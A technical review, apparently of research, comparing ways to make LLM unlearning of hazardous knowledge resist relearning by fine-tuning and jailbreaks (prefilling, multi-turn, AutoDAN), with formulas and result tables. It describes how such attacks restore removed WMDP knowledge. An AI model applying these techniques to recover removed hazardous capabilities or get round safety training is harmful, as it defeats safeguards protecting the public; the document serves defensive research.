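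FRP did better against an attacker with only retain data, as expected from the argument about silent channels. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, this attack raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 47.9 to 55.2 percent, while the accuracy of an FRP version fell from 42.9 to 41.7 percent. But FRP had removed only part of the knowledge, since the reference model scored 58.3 percent and guessing would score 25 percent. FRP also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8 to 66.8.

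None of these comparisons includes SAM or measures sharpness, so they test distance, not flatness. The argument about silent channels, however, is about a kind of flatness. If a channel is silent on the attack data, changing its weights doesn't affect the attacker's loss, so that loss is exactly flat along the path back to the original weights. This is a much narrower requirement than flatness in every direction.

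### Large and small components

Xiao and colleagues looked for the location of the change in the model's activations. They recorded these on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which they vary most. A few dominant components carry most of the variance, and thousands of minor ones share the rest. For each component they measured how much unlearning moved the activations and how much of that movement relearning reversed:

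$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k \rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k \rangle}.$$

Here $v_k$ is the direction of component $k$, and $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models. If unlearning lowers a component from 5 to 1 and the attack raises it back to 4, recovery is 0.75.

Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes. Relearning reversed much less of the changes to minor components. NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking showed the same pattern, as did gradient ascent when Xiao and colleagues repeated it on a quarter, a half and three quarters of the forget set.

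Their explanation treats a small change in the weights as a linear change in the activations. The training signal from each example then varies mainly along the same directions as the activations, so unlearning moves the dominant components most. The attack data resemble the forget data and share these directions. Each attack step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining change, and that fraction is proportional to the component's variance $\sigma_k^2$. After $T$ steps,

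$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T},$$

where $c$ is a constant that includes the learning rate. Take $c = 0.01$ and an attack of 50 steps. For a component with a variance of 10, the exponent is −5 and recovery is 99.3 percent. For one with a variance of 0.1, the exponent is −0.05 and recovery is 4.9 percent. The attacker needs 23 steps to reverse 90 percent of the change in the first component and about 2,300 steps in the second.

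By this formula, every component recovers eventually. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components hold details specific to single examples, so their gradients mostly cancel in a batch. They estimate the signal-to-noise ratio as $\sqrt{B\rho/(1-\rho)}$, where $B$ is the batch size and $\rho$ is the share of a component's variance that related examples have in common. For a batch of 4, the ratio is 6 when $\rho$ is 0.9 and 0.2 when $\rho$ is 0.01. They infer that no amount of fine-tuning on related data can reliably restore the minor components. The ratio doesn't support that claim unless $\rho$ is zero, because it grows with batch size. When $\rho$ is 0.01, a batch of 400 raises it from 0.2 to 2.

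The derivation also assumes that RMU's target contributes little to the gradients. RMU pushes every activation towards this target, a single random vector whose length the developer chooses, so the contribution could be large. The measurements for RMU are better evidence than this part of the proof.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) applies this idea by subtracting from each activation its parts along the mean direction and the top components before computing the forget loss. It removes 8 directions in all for biology and 32 for cybersecurity and dates. Changing those parts then no longer helps lower the loss, so forgetting has to happen in other directions. The table gives accuracy on held-out facts after retraining on T, so lower is better. CIR, the earlier method, filters common directions out of each weight update.

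| Base method | Cyber, without → with MCU | Biology, without → with MCU | Dates, without → with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 → 53.9 | 49.8 → 48.7 | 64.3 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 → 52.0 | 58.8 → 57.5 | 51.5 → 49.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 → 43.3 | 47.6 → 39.5 | 37.4 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 → 31.6 | 29.7 → 26.4 | 39.4 → 30.9 |

Without CIR, five of the six gains are below four points, and the sixth comes with a drop of nearly five points in MMLU. If changes to dominant components were the main reason unlearning fails, redirecting the loss should have helped more. However, Xiao and colleagues say that MCU can't keep the weight updates strictly within the minor components, which may be why it needs CIR.

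A control experiment gives better causal evidence. It started from MLP Breaking with CIR and removed either the top 32 directions, the next 32 or 32 random ones. Accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack was 31.6 percent with the top directions removed, 36.9 with the next 32 removed, 37.6 with random ones removed and 37.2 with none removed. Only removing the top directions helped, and the same was true for biology. Adding MCU to this base method also lowered accuracy after the attack on all three datasets for Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

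Distance could still be part of the explanation. Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally well, but to reach that point MCU needed 208 unlearning steps on cybersecurity and 231 on biology, while the base method needed 96 and 154. The extra steps may have moved the weights further from their original values, and the comparison doesn't match models on distance.

They also tried an attack that trains the unlearned model's activations to match the original's. With MLP Breaking and CIR, accuracy on cybersecurity rose from 19.1 to 35.8 percent. With MCU added, it rose only from 25.8 to 28.7 percent. They describe this attack as a strictly stronger threat, but on cybersecurity it recovered less accuracy from both models than ordinary retraining did. The attack also requires the original model, and someone who has that has no need to attack the unlearned one.

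### Flat in which direction?

The minor-components account is less of a rival to flatness than it first appears. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues explain CIR through the curvature of the relearning loss. Near the original model, they treat this loss as a bowl. If unlearning has moved the weights along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ leaves a share of

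$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^T \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}$$

of that movement after $T$ steps. This is the recovery formula again, with $\eta\lambda$ in place of $c\,\sigma_k^2$. The two are related because a direction in which activations vary a lot tends to have high curvature. Under the appendix's assumptions, CIR works because it puts the changes where the attacker's loss is flat.

SAM is meant to reshape the loss landscape around the unlearned model, while CIR uses directions that are already flat. Xiao and colleagues report that SAM's changes still fall mainly along the dominant components, which may be why its gains were inconsistent in their re-test.

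In the bowl, flatness and distance are also linked. To raise the attacker's loss by 4 along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the weights must move $\sqrt{8/\lambda}$, which is 0.9 for a curvature of 10 and 8.9 for a curvature of 0.1. If two models have forgotten equally well, the one that forgot along a flatter direction must have moved further. Distance could therefore predict resistance even if the actual cause were the curvature along the way back.

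### Paths between models

The bowl does not fully describe how forgetting changes along a path through weight space. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, first tested models along straight lines from original models to their unlearned versions. Forgetting did not build up evenly, and a model could behave much like the original for most of the line, then forget sharply within a short stretch. On MUSE, verbatim recall fell before knowledge of the content. If the sharp change comes near the unlearned end, an attacker has to undo only a small part of the total movement, so distance from the original overstates the protection.

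They then looked for curved paths between pairs of unlearned models. They trained the midpoint of each curve to keep prediction loss low on the retain set and high on the forget set, and tested 16 points along the curve. Such curves often connected models unlearned with different random seeds. The barriers were larger when only one model in a pair had trained on its examples in a planned order or with a second-order optimiser.

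A smooth path doesn't guarantee good unlearning, since some connected two models that had both forgotten poorly. A path can also be smooth in one measure and rough in another. For RMU on news articles, forgetting and retained knowledge hardly changed along a path, but a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100. A smooth forget loss is therefore only indirect evidence about relearning.

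Cheng and Amiri also averaged the weights of two NPO models and three points on the curve between them, which lowered accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions from 24.1 to 21.5 percent. After fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text, the averaged model stayed unlearned much better than the standard NPO model. Cheng and Amiri attribute this to a smoother loss landscape, as Fan and colleagues do for SAM. But averaging can also change how far the weights are from the original model's and how deeply the model forgets. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text is also a mild attack compared with fine-tuning on facts from the forgotten field.

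### An experiment on flatness alone

To isolate flatness, an experiment would compare models at the same distance from the original, with the same prediction loss on the forget set and the same general ability, but with different sharpness along the attack path. Such models can exist because real loss landscapes aren't perfect bowls. Suppose two models are each at a distance of 1 from the original, with a prediction loss 4 higher than the original's. On the way back, the first model's loss falls with a constant slope of 4. The second's falls with a slope of 0.5 over the first 0.6 of the distance and 9.25 over the rest. After five steps of length 0.1, the loss has fallen by 2.0 in the first model and 0.25 in the second. After ten steps, it has fallen by 4 in both. Flatness would show up as a delay, so the experiment has to record the loss throughout the attack.

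Researchers could get suitable models by running NPO many times with different SAM radii, learning rates and numbers of steps, then picking pairs that match. They should measure sharpness along the path of one attack and use it to predict the result of another attack that uses different data, so that they aren't predicting an attack's result from measurements of that same attack.

A control for SAM would reverse the perturbation, taking the second gradient at $\theta - \delta^*$ instead of $\theta + \delta^*$. In the earlier two-weight model, this gradient is $(2.4, 4)$ where SAM's is $(3.6, 4)$, so the control puts less weight on the direction with high curvature. It uses the same compute and makes the same number of updates as SAM. If SAM's models still resist relearning better than the control's once distance and forgetting match, and the advantage grows as the attack path gets flatter,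 flatness is probably the cause. If the advantage disappears, SAM helps because its models move further or forget more.

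## How does perturbing weights compare with perturbing activations?

SAM simulates an attack by changing the model's weights, whereas other defences simulate one by changing only the activations. Researchers developed these other defences mainly against jailbreaks, but they may also help against relearning, because fine-tuning can change a model's answers only by changing its activations.

### Latent adversarial training

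Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains the model to resist them. The search is slow because words can't change by small amounts. Activations can, so a simulated attacker can adjust them by following a gradient. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, do this with a method called latent adversarial training (LAT), where "latent" refers to the internal activations. For unlearning, one training step goes roughly as follows:

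1. Run the model on a forget example up to a chosen layer, where each token has an activation.
2. Search for a change to each activation, within a length limit, so that together the changes make the model predict the forget text well again.
3. With the changes in place, compute the forget loss and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Remove the changes and update the weights with that gradient and a retain gradient.

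The search in line 2 solves

$$\min_{\lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\left(F_\theta(h + d),\, y\right),$$

where $h$ stands for the activations, $d$ for the changes, $F_\theta$ for the rest of the model after the chosen layer, $y$ for the forget text and $L$ for the prediction loss. It takes several gradient steps on $d$, and whenever $d$ becomes too long, it shrinks $d$ back to the limit. If the limit is 2 and a step leads to $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, the search continues from $(1.2, 1.6)$.

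When SAM is used with RMU, the weight change that most increases the forget loss may not restore hazardous answers. LAT avoids this problem because its simulated attacker lowers the prediction loss, as a real attacker would, and only the defender uses RMU's loss. SAM could do the same by choosing its weight perturbation to lower the prediction loss.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on WMDP with Zephyr-7B. Their relearning attack trained the unlearned model up to 20 times on the same two forget examples, and they recorded the highest accuracy among three checkpoints. A version of gradient ascent had cut biology accuracy from 62.5 to 37.4 percent, and the attack restored it to 63.0. With LAT added, unlearning cut accuracy to 26.9 percent, and the attack raised it to 55.4. On average, the attack closed 74.7 percent of the gap to the original model without LAT and 59.9 percent with it.

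Much of this advantage comes from deeper forgetting before the attack. On the cybersecurity questions, the attack raised accuracy by 6.6 points both for RMU (from 28.4 to 35.0 percent) and for RMU with LAT (from 24.4 to 31.0 percent). Accuracy after the attack was still lower with LAT, but recovery was no slower. For RMU on biology, accuracy after the attack was 50.3 percent without LAT and 43.0 percent with it. The standard errors over three runs were 5.8 and 7.4, so this difference could be due to chance.

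LAT also made forgetting more resistant to prompts. When the prompt contained a summary of the Harry Potter books, Llama-2 models revealed less about them with LAT, and the familiarity score fell from 0.116 to 0.039. LAT also lowered MMLU from 45.6 to 43.9 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues found the method hard to tune because the results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

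### Vaccine: activation changes against fine-tuning

*Vaccine* (2024) perturbs activations to defend against a threat that changes weights. In the scenario it considers, a company lets customers fine-tune its model, and some customers' data contain harmful examples. The company applies the perturbations earlier, while training the model to give safe answers.

*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes the method as running the model forwards and backwards twice in each training step. The first run finds a worst-case perturbation for the activations at every layer. The second adds these perturbations and computes the gradient that updates the weights. This trains the model to keep a low loss on safe answers even when its activations shift, as they will during fine-tuning.

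SAM uses its two gradients in the same way. Unlike the version of LAT above, Vaccine doesn't target a particular unwanted answer. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted attacks for training models against jailbreaks. Training with untargeted attacks worked about as well on some tests and much worse on others.

*Vaccine* reports that its models give far fewer unsafe answers after harmful fine-tuning and do about as well on ordinary tasks. The method uses a lot of memory because it stores perturbations for every layer as well as the activations and gradients. *Targeted Vaccine* therefore perturbs only some layers. Neither method has a forget loss, so their results concern whether a model keeps refusing unsafe requests, whereas relearning attacks test whether it regains lost knowledge.

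### The same attack in a single layer

The algebra of one linear layer shows why a defence against activation changes might also work against weight changes. The layer multiplies an incoming activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. Suppose an attacker adds $d$ to the output, so that it becomes $Wh + d$. The attacker could get the same output by leaving the activations alone and changing the weights by

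$$\Delta W = \frac{d\, h^\top}{\lVert h \rVert^2},$$

because

$$\Delta W\, h = d\, \frac{h^\top h}{\lVert h \rVert^2} = d.$$

For example, let $h = (3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 0)$. The squared length of $h$ is 25, so the first row of $\Delta W$ is $(0.12, 0.16)$ and the second row is zero. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $h$ gives $(0.36 + 0.64, 0) = (1, 0)$, which equals $d$ as required.

This $\Delta W$ has length $\lVert d \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$, which is 0.2 in the example. No shorter weight change can produce $d$, because a matrix of length $s$ can't turn $h$ into anything longer than $s \lVert h \rVert$. For the same $d$, the attack therefore needs a smaller weight change when the activation is longer.

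The link also runs the other way. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $g\, h^\top$, where $g$ is now the gradient with respect to the layer's output. SAM rescales this to length $\rho$, and the perturbed layer's output then moves by

$$\rho\, \frac{g\, h^\top}{\lVert g \rVert \lVert h \rVert}\, h = \rho \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

Under the same linear approximation, this is the worst activation change of length $\rho \lVert h \rVert$. SAM and a single-step activation attack are therefore the same method when there is one token and one layer. With a radius of 0.01 and an activation of length 50, the output moves by 0.5.

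With more tokens they come apart, because every token passes through the same weights. The weight change above moves the output for another activation $h'$ by

$$\Delta W\, h' = d\, \frac{h^\top h'}{\lVert h \rVert^2}.$$

The output moves by $0.96\,d$ for $h' = (4, 3)$, which points in nearly the same direction as $h$, and doesn't move for $h' = (4, -3)$, which is at right angles to $h$. An activation attacker isn't constrained in this way and picks a separate change for every token of every example.

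Weights must change much more than activations when similar tokens need opposite changes in output. For example, if a layer with a single output receives the activations $(1, 0)$ for one token and $(1, 0.1)$ for another, an activation attacker can raise the output by 1 for the first token and lower it by 1 for the second, using changes of length 1. A weight attacker has to use the same change $(a, b)$ for both tokens, with $a = 1$ and $a + 0.1b = -1$, so $b = -20$.

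Within one layer, activation changes are a more powerful attack than weight changes. If a layer's output can safely move by up to $\varepsilon$ for every token, the layer can also withstand any weight change whose norm is at most $\varepsilon$ divided by the norm of the largest incoming activation. Withstanding those weight changes doesn't guarantee that it can withstand the activation changes. Training for this extra protection may reduce the model's general ability, because the model has to resist many activation changes that no fine-tuning run could produce.

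In a whole model, the advantage is less clear. Perturbing the activations at layer 7 can imitate changes to the weights in layers 1 to 7, but not to those in layers 8 to 32, which real fine-tuning also changes. Vaccine includes the later layers by perturbing the activations at every layer. LAT searches for the worst perturbations only on its training examples, so it doesn't establish the safe distance that the one-layer argument assumes.

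### SAM and adversarial training

If the two kinds of perturbation are so closely related, training against one should give some protection against the other. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* with inputs, which are in effect the first layer's incoming activations. They reason that because a layer computes $Wx$, changing either $W$ or $x$ shifts the output that later layers receive, so learning to tolerate one kind of shift may help with the other.

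Their proof covers a very simple classifier. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $n$ features are noisy, with a small average of $\eta y$ and a variance of 1. The classifier adds up the features with weights $w_1, \dots, w_{n+1}$ and predicts the sign of the total. A small perturbation can't flip the sign of the first feature, but it can cancel the weak signal in the others. A classifier is therefore more robust when it relies more on the first feature, which the ratio

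$$R = \frac{w_1}{w_2 + \dots + w_{n+1}}$$

measures. Ordinary training leads to $R^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} / (2n\eta)$. Adversarial training, with input changes of up to $\varepsilon < \eta$ per feature, gives

$$R_{AT} = R^*\, \frac{\eta}{\eta - \varepsilon},$$

and SAM with a small radius $\rho$ gives

$$R_{SAM} \approx R^* \left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2\right).$$

With $p = 0.9$, $n = 10$ and $\eta = 0.2$, ordinary training gives a ratio of 0.549. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.1 doubles the ratio to 1.10, while SAM with a radius of 0.1 raises it only to 0.553. Comparing the sizes of these increases requires care, because the adversarial limit applies to inputs and SAM's radius applies to weights, which can be scaled up or down together without changing any prediction.

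Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't directly extend to networks with several layers, but their experiments on image classifiers show the same pattern. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, before and after an attack that alters the images slightly.

| Training | Accuracy on normal images, % | Accuracy under attack, % |
|---|---|---|
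| Ordinary, Adam | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary, plain gradient descent | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, small perturbations | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, large perturbations | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM perturbs weights during training, but it also gives some protection against perturbed inputs without lowering accuracy. Adversarial training gives much more protection but lowers accuracy by a few points. On a small language model that classifies film reviews, SAM cut the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7 to 17.1 percent and of another from 84.1 to 74.5 percent.

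### Jailbreaks against smoothed models

Fan and colleagues looked for the same effect in unlearned language models. For each prompt, they used an automatic search to find a prefix that brings back hazardous answers. Plain NPO lost a significant part of its unlearning effectiveness on WMDP under this attack, while NPO with SAM and NPO with randomised smoothing lost none.

They explain this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unlearned and the original model, measured at each token of an answer:

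$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p_u(v) \log \frac{p_u(v)}{p_o(v)},$$

where $p_u(v)$ and $p_o(v)$ are the probabilities that the unlearned and original models give to token $v$. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the original model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If unlearning changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. If it swaps them, the divergence is 1.76.

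By this measure, plain NPO barely changed the first few tokens of an answer, and smoothing changed them more. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a jailbreak that gets a hazardous answer started may get the rest as well. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on deeper forgetting at the start of the answer, not on flatness. A prefix can also move the activations much further than a weight change of length 0.01 would, so it is not a small perturbation.

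Yan et al. report less favourable results. They attacked Llama-2-7B models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material and counted how often another language model classified the answers as harmful. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation, prefilling writes the first 15 tokens of the answer for the model, and AutoDAN generates jailbreak prompts automatically. All numbers are percentages, and lower is better except for MMLU.

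| Model | MMLU | Biology questions | Multi-turn | Prefilling | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 48.9 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 17.8 |
| NPO | 23.0 | 24.7 | 21.9 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain loss | 32.1 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 40.0 | 10.2 |
| NPO + SAM | 27.9 | 34.4 | 24.1 | 32.5 | 0.6 |
| PRISM | 26.2 | 25.1 | 19.6 | 29.3 | 0.0 |

Plain NPO resisted attacks at least as well as NPO with SAM, but its MMLU score was below random guessing, so it resisted because the model was broken. NPO with a retain loss is a better comparison because it forgot about as much as the SAM model. The SAM model did better against all three attacks but scored four points lower on MMLU. On another model, Ministral-8B, the SAM version did slightly better than NPO with a retain loss against multi-turn attacks (8.5 compared with 9.9 percent) and slightly worse against prefilling (20.0 compared with 17.9 percent),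 even though it had forgotten far more.

The prefilling column also helps test the early-token explanation. Prefilling supplies the first tokens of the answer, so the attack should still work on a model that has changed little except how its answers begin. On Llama-2, SAM lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, from 38.2 percent for the original model to 32.5 percent.

### Smoothing both

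PRISM combines SAM with perturbed activations. Yan et al. first train a probe to classify text as harmful or harmless from a model's average activation at one layer. During this training, they shift every entry of the activation by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the probe's loss. With 4,096 entries, the shift has a Euclidean length of 0.64.

They then freeze the probe and unlearn. The forget loss is the NPO loss plus a term that is low when the probe labels forget examples as harmless. SAM perturbs the weights with a radius of about 0.01, and a projection removes the component of the forget gradient along the retain gradient.

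Unlike LAT, PRISM never runs the language model with perturbed activations. The perturbations only make the probe more robust. Unlearning could therefore move activations into a region the probe classifies as harmless, while the knowledge stays in the model in another form.

Yan et al. removed each part of PRISM in turn and tested the resulting models on the Harry Potter books. Before the attack, which was 100 steps of relearning, every version scored zero on both verbatim recall and knowledge of the books. Lower is better in the last two columns.

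| Version | Retain-set knowledge before attack | Verbatim recall after attack | Knowledge of the books after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 49.6 | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| Without the probe | 36.5 | 11.1 | 41.0 |
| Without SAM | 45.6 | 16.7 | 32.3 |
| Without the projection | 32.6 | 15.7 | 29.1 |
| Without the probe and the projection | 30.5 | 17.7 | 32.6 |

SAM reduced the recovery of exact wording by ten points but did not reduce the recovery of content knowledge. The probe reduced both and also preserved retain-set knowledge. So the activation side of the method seems to help against an attack on the weights, though perhaps because the probe gives a better forget loss and not because it was trained with perturbations. An ablation that trained the probe without perturbations would distinguish these explanations.

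No ablation tests PRISM's parts separately against jailbreaks, which the probe was meant to stop. In the jailbreak table, attacks succeed least often against PRISM, but its MMLU score of 26.2 percent is close to what guessing would give. The Ministral-8B results are better evidence for PRISM. Multi-turn and prefilling attacks succeeded slightly less often against it than against SAM, and it scored 38.5 percent on MMLU compared with SAM's 23.8, although the original model scored 64.0.

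### Both families under the same attacks

Yan et al. also compared SAM and LAT on the Harry Potter books, with 100 forget examples as attack data. After 100 steps, verbatim recall was 17.4 for NPO with SAM and 98.4 for RMU with LAT. Without any perturbation, recall was 17.5 for NPO with a retain loss and 97.0 for RMU. SAM and LAT therefore each changed recall by less than two points, and nearly all of the gap came from the choice between NPO and RMU.

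A larger test includes LAT but not SAM. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the models in eleven ways. Five attacks changed the prompt, and six changed activations or weights. Of those six, fine-tuning was especially effective. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for four of the methods, each at the training checkpoint with the best balance between forgetting and general ability. Representation rerouting unlearns by changing the model's activations on hazardous text. MT-Bench scores the quality of longer answers, here out of ten.

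| Method | No attack, % | Best prompt attack, % | Best attack on activations or weights, % | MMLU, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

LAT made no visible difference to relearning resistance here. Accuracy rose by about 31 points for RMU and 32 for RMU with LAT, and unlearning had removed less knowledge from the LAT model to begin with. This conflicts with the gains Sheshadri and colleagues report. Differences in the models and the strength of unlearning may explain part of the conflict, and LAT's sensitivity to its settings could explain the rest.

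TAR, which trains against whole simulated fine-tuning runs, was the only method that kept accuracy below 57 percent. But Che and colleagues found that its model often had difficulty writing fluent text, and the MT-Bench score confirms this. The results for representation rerouting show that resistance to prompt attacks is a poor guide to resistance to fine-tuning, since the best prompt attack raised its accuracy by two points and the best tampering attack raised it by 40.

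Compute and training time are as hard to compare as results. In Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, training with both LAT and attacks on the input embeddings took nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training. A baseline that searched for adversarial prompts took more than 6,500 times as many. In Yan et al.'s tests, a training step took 6.5 seconds with plain NPO, 7.7 with a retain loss and 11.1 with SAM. PRISM and RMU with LAT each took about 11.2 seconds. But RMU trains only a few layers, so we can't tell from these times how much time the perturbation adds.

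LAT's perturbations take less memory than SAM's. If a layer's activations have 4,096 numbers per token, perturbing them for a 512-token passage requires storing about two million numbers, whereas perturbing all the weights in a 7B model requires storing seven billion. LAT's total grows with the batch size and the number of layers perturbed.

| Method | Main threat | Extra cost | Typical failure |
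|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Fine-tuning on forget data | One more forget gradient per step | Longer or faster fine-tuning restores the knowledge |
| LAT | Jailbreaks, and to some extent relearning | Several search steps for each training step | A few fine-tuning steps restore much of the knowledge, and tuning is difficult |
| Vaccine | Harmful examples in customers' data | A second pass, and memory for every layer | Trains safe answers without removing knowledge |
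| PRISM | Jailbreaks and relearning | About the same time per step as SAM, plus training a probe | Loses general ability |

None of these papers compares SAM with LAT on the same forget loss, at equal general ability and with equal compute. *TamperBench* (2026) should make that easier, because it collects fine-tuning attacks and defences in one toolkit and measures harmfulness and general ability after each attack. A test of unlearning would also need a score for recovered knowledge, such as accuracy on held-out facts. Until someone runs such a comparison, the case for perturbing weights instead of activations rests mainly on the geometric argument that relearning changes weights in every layer at once.
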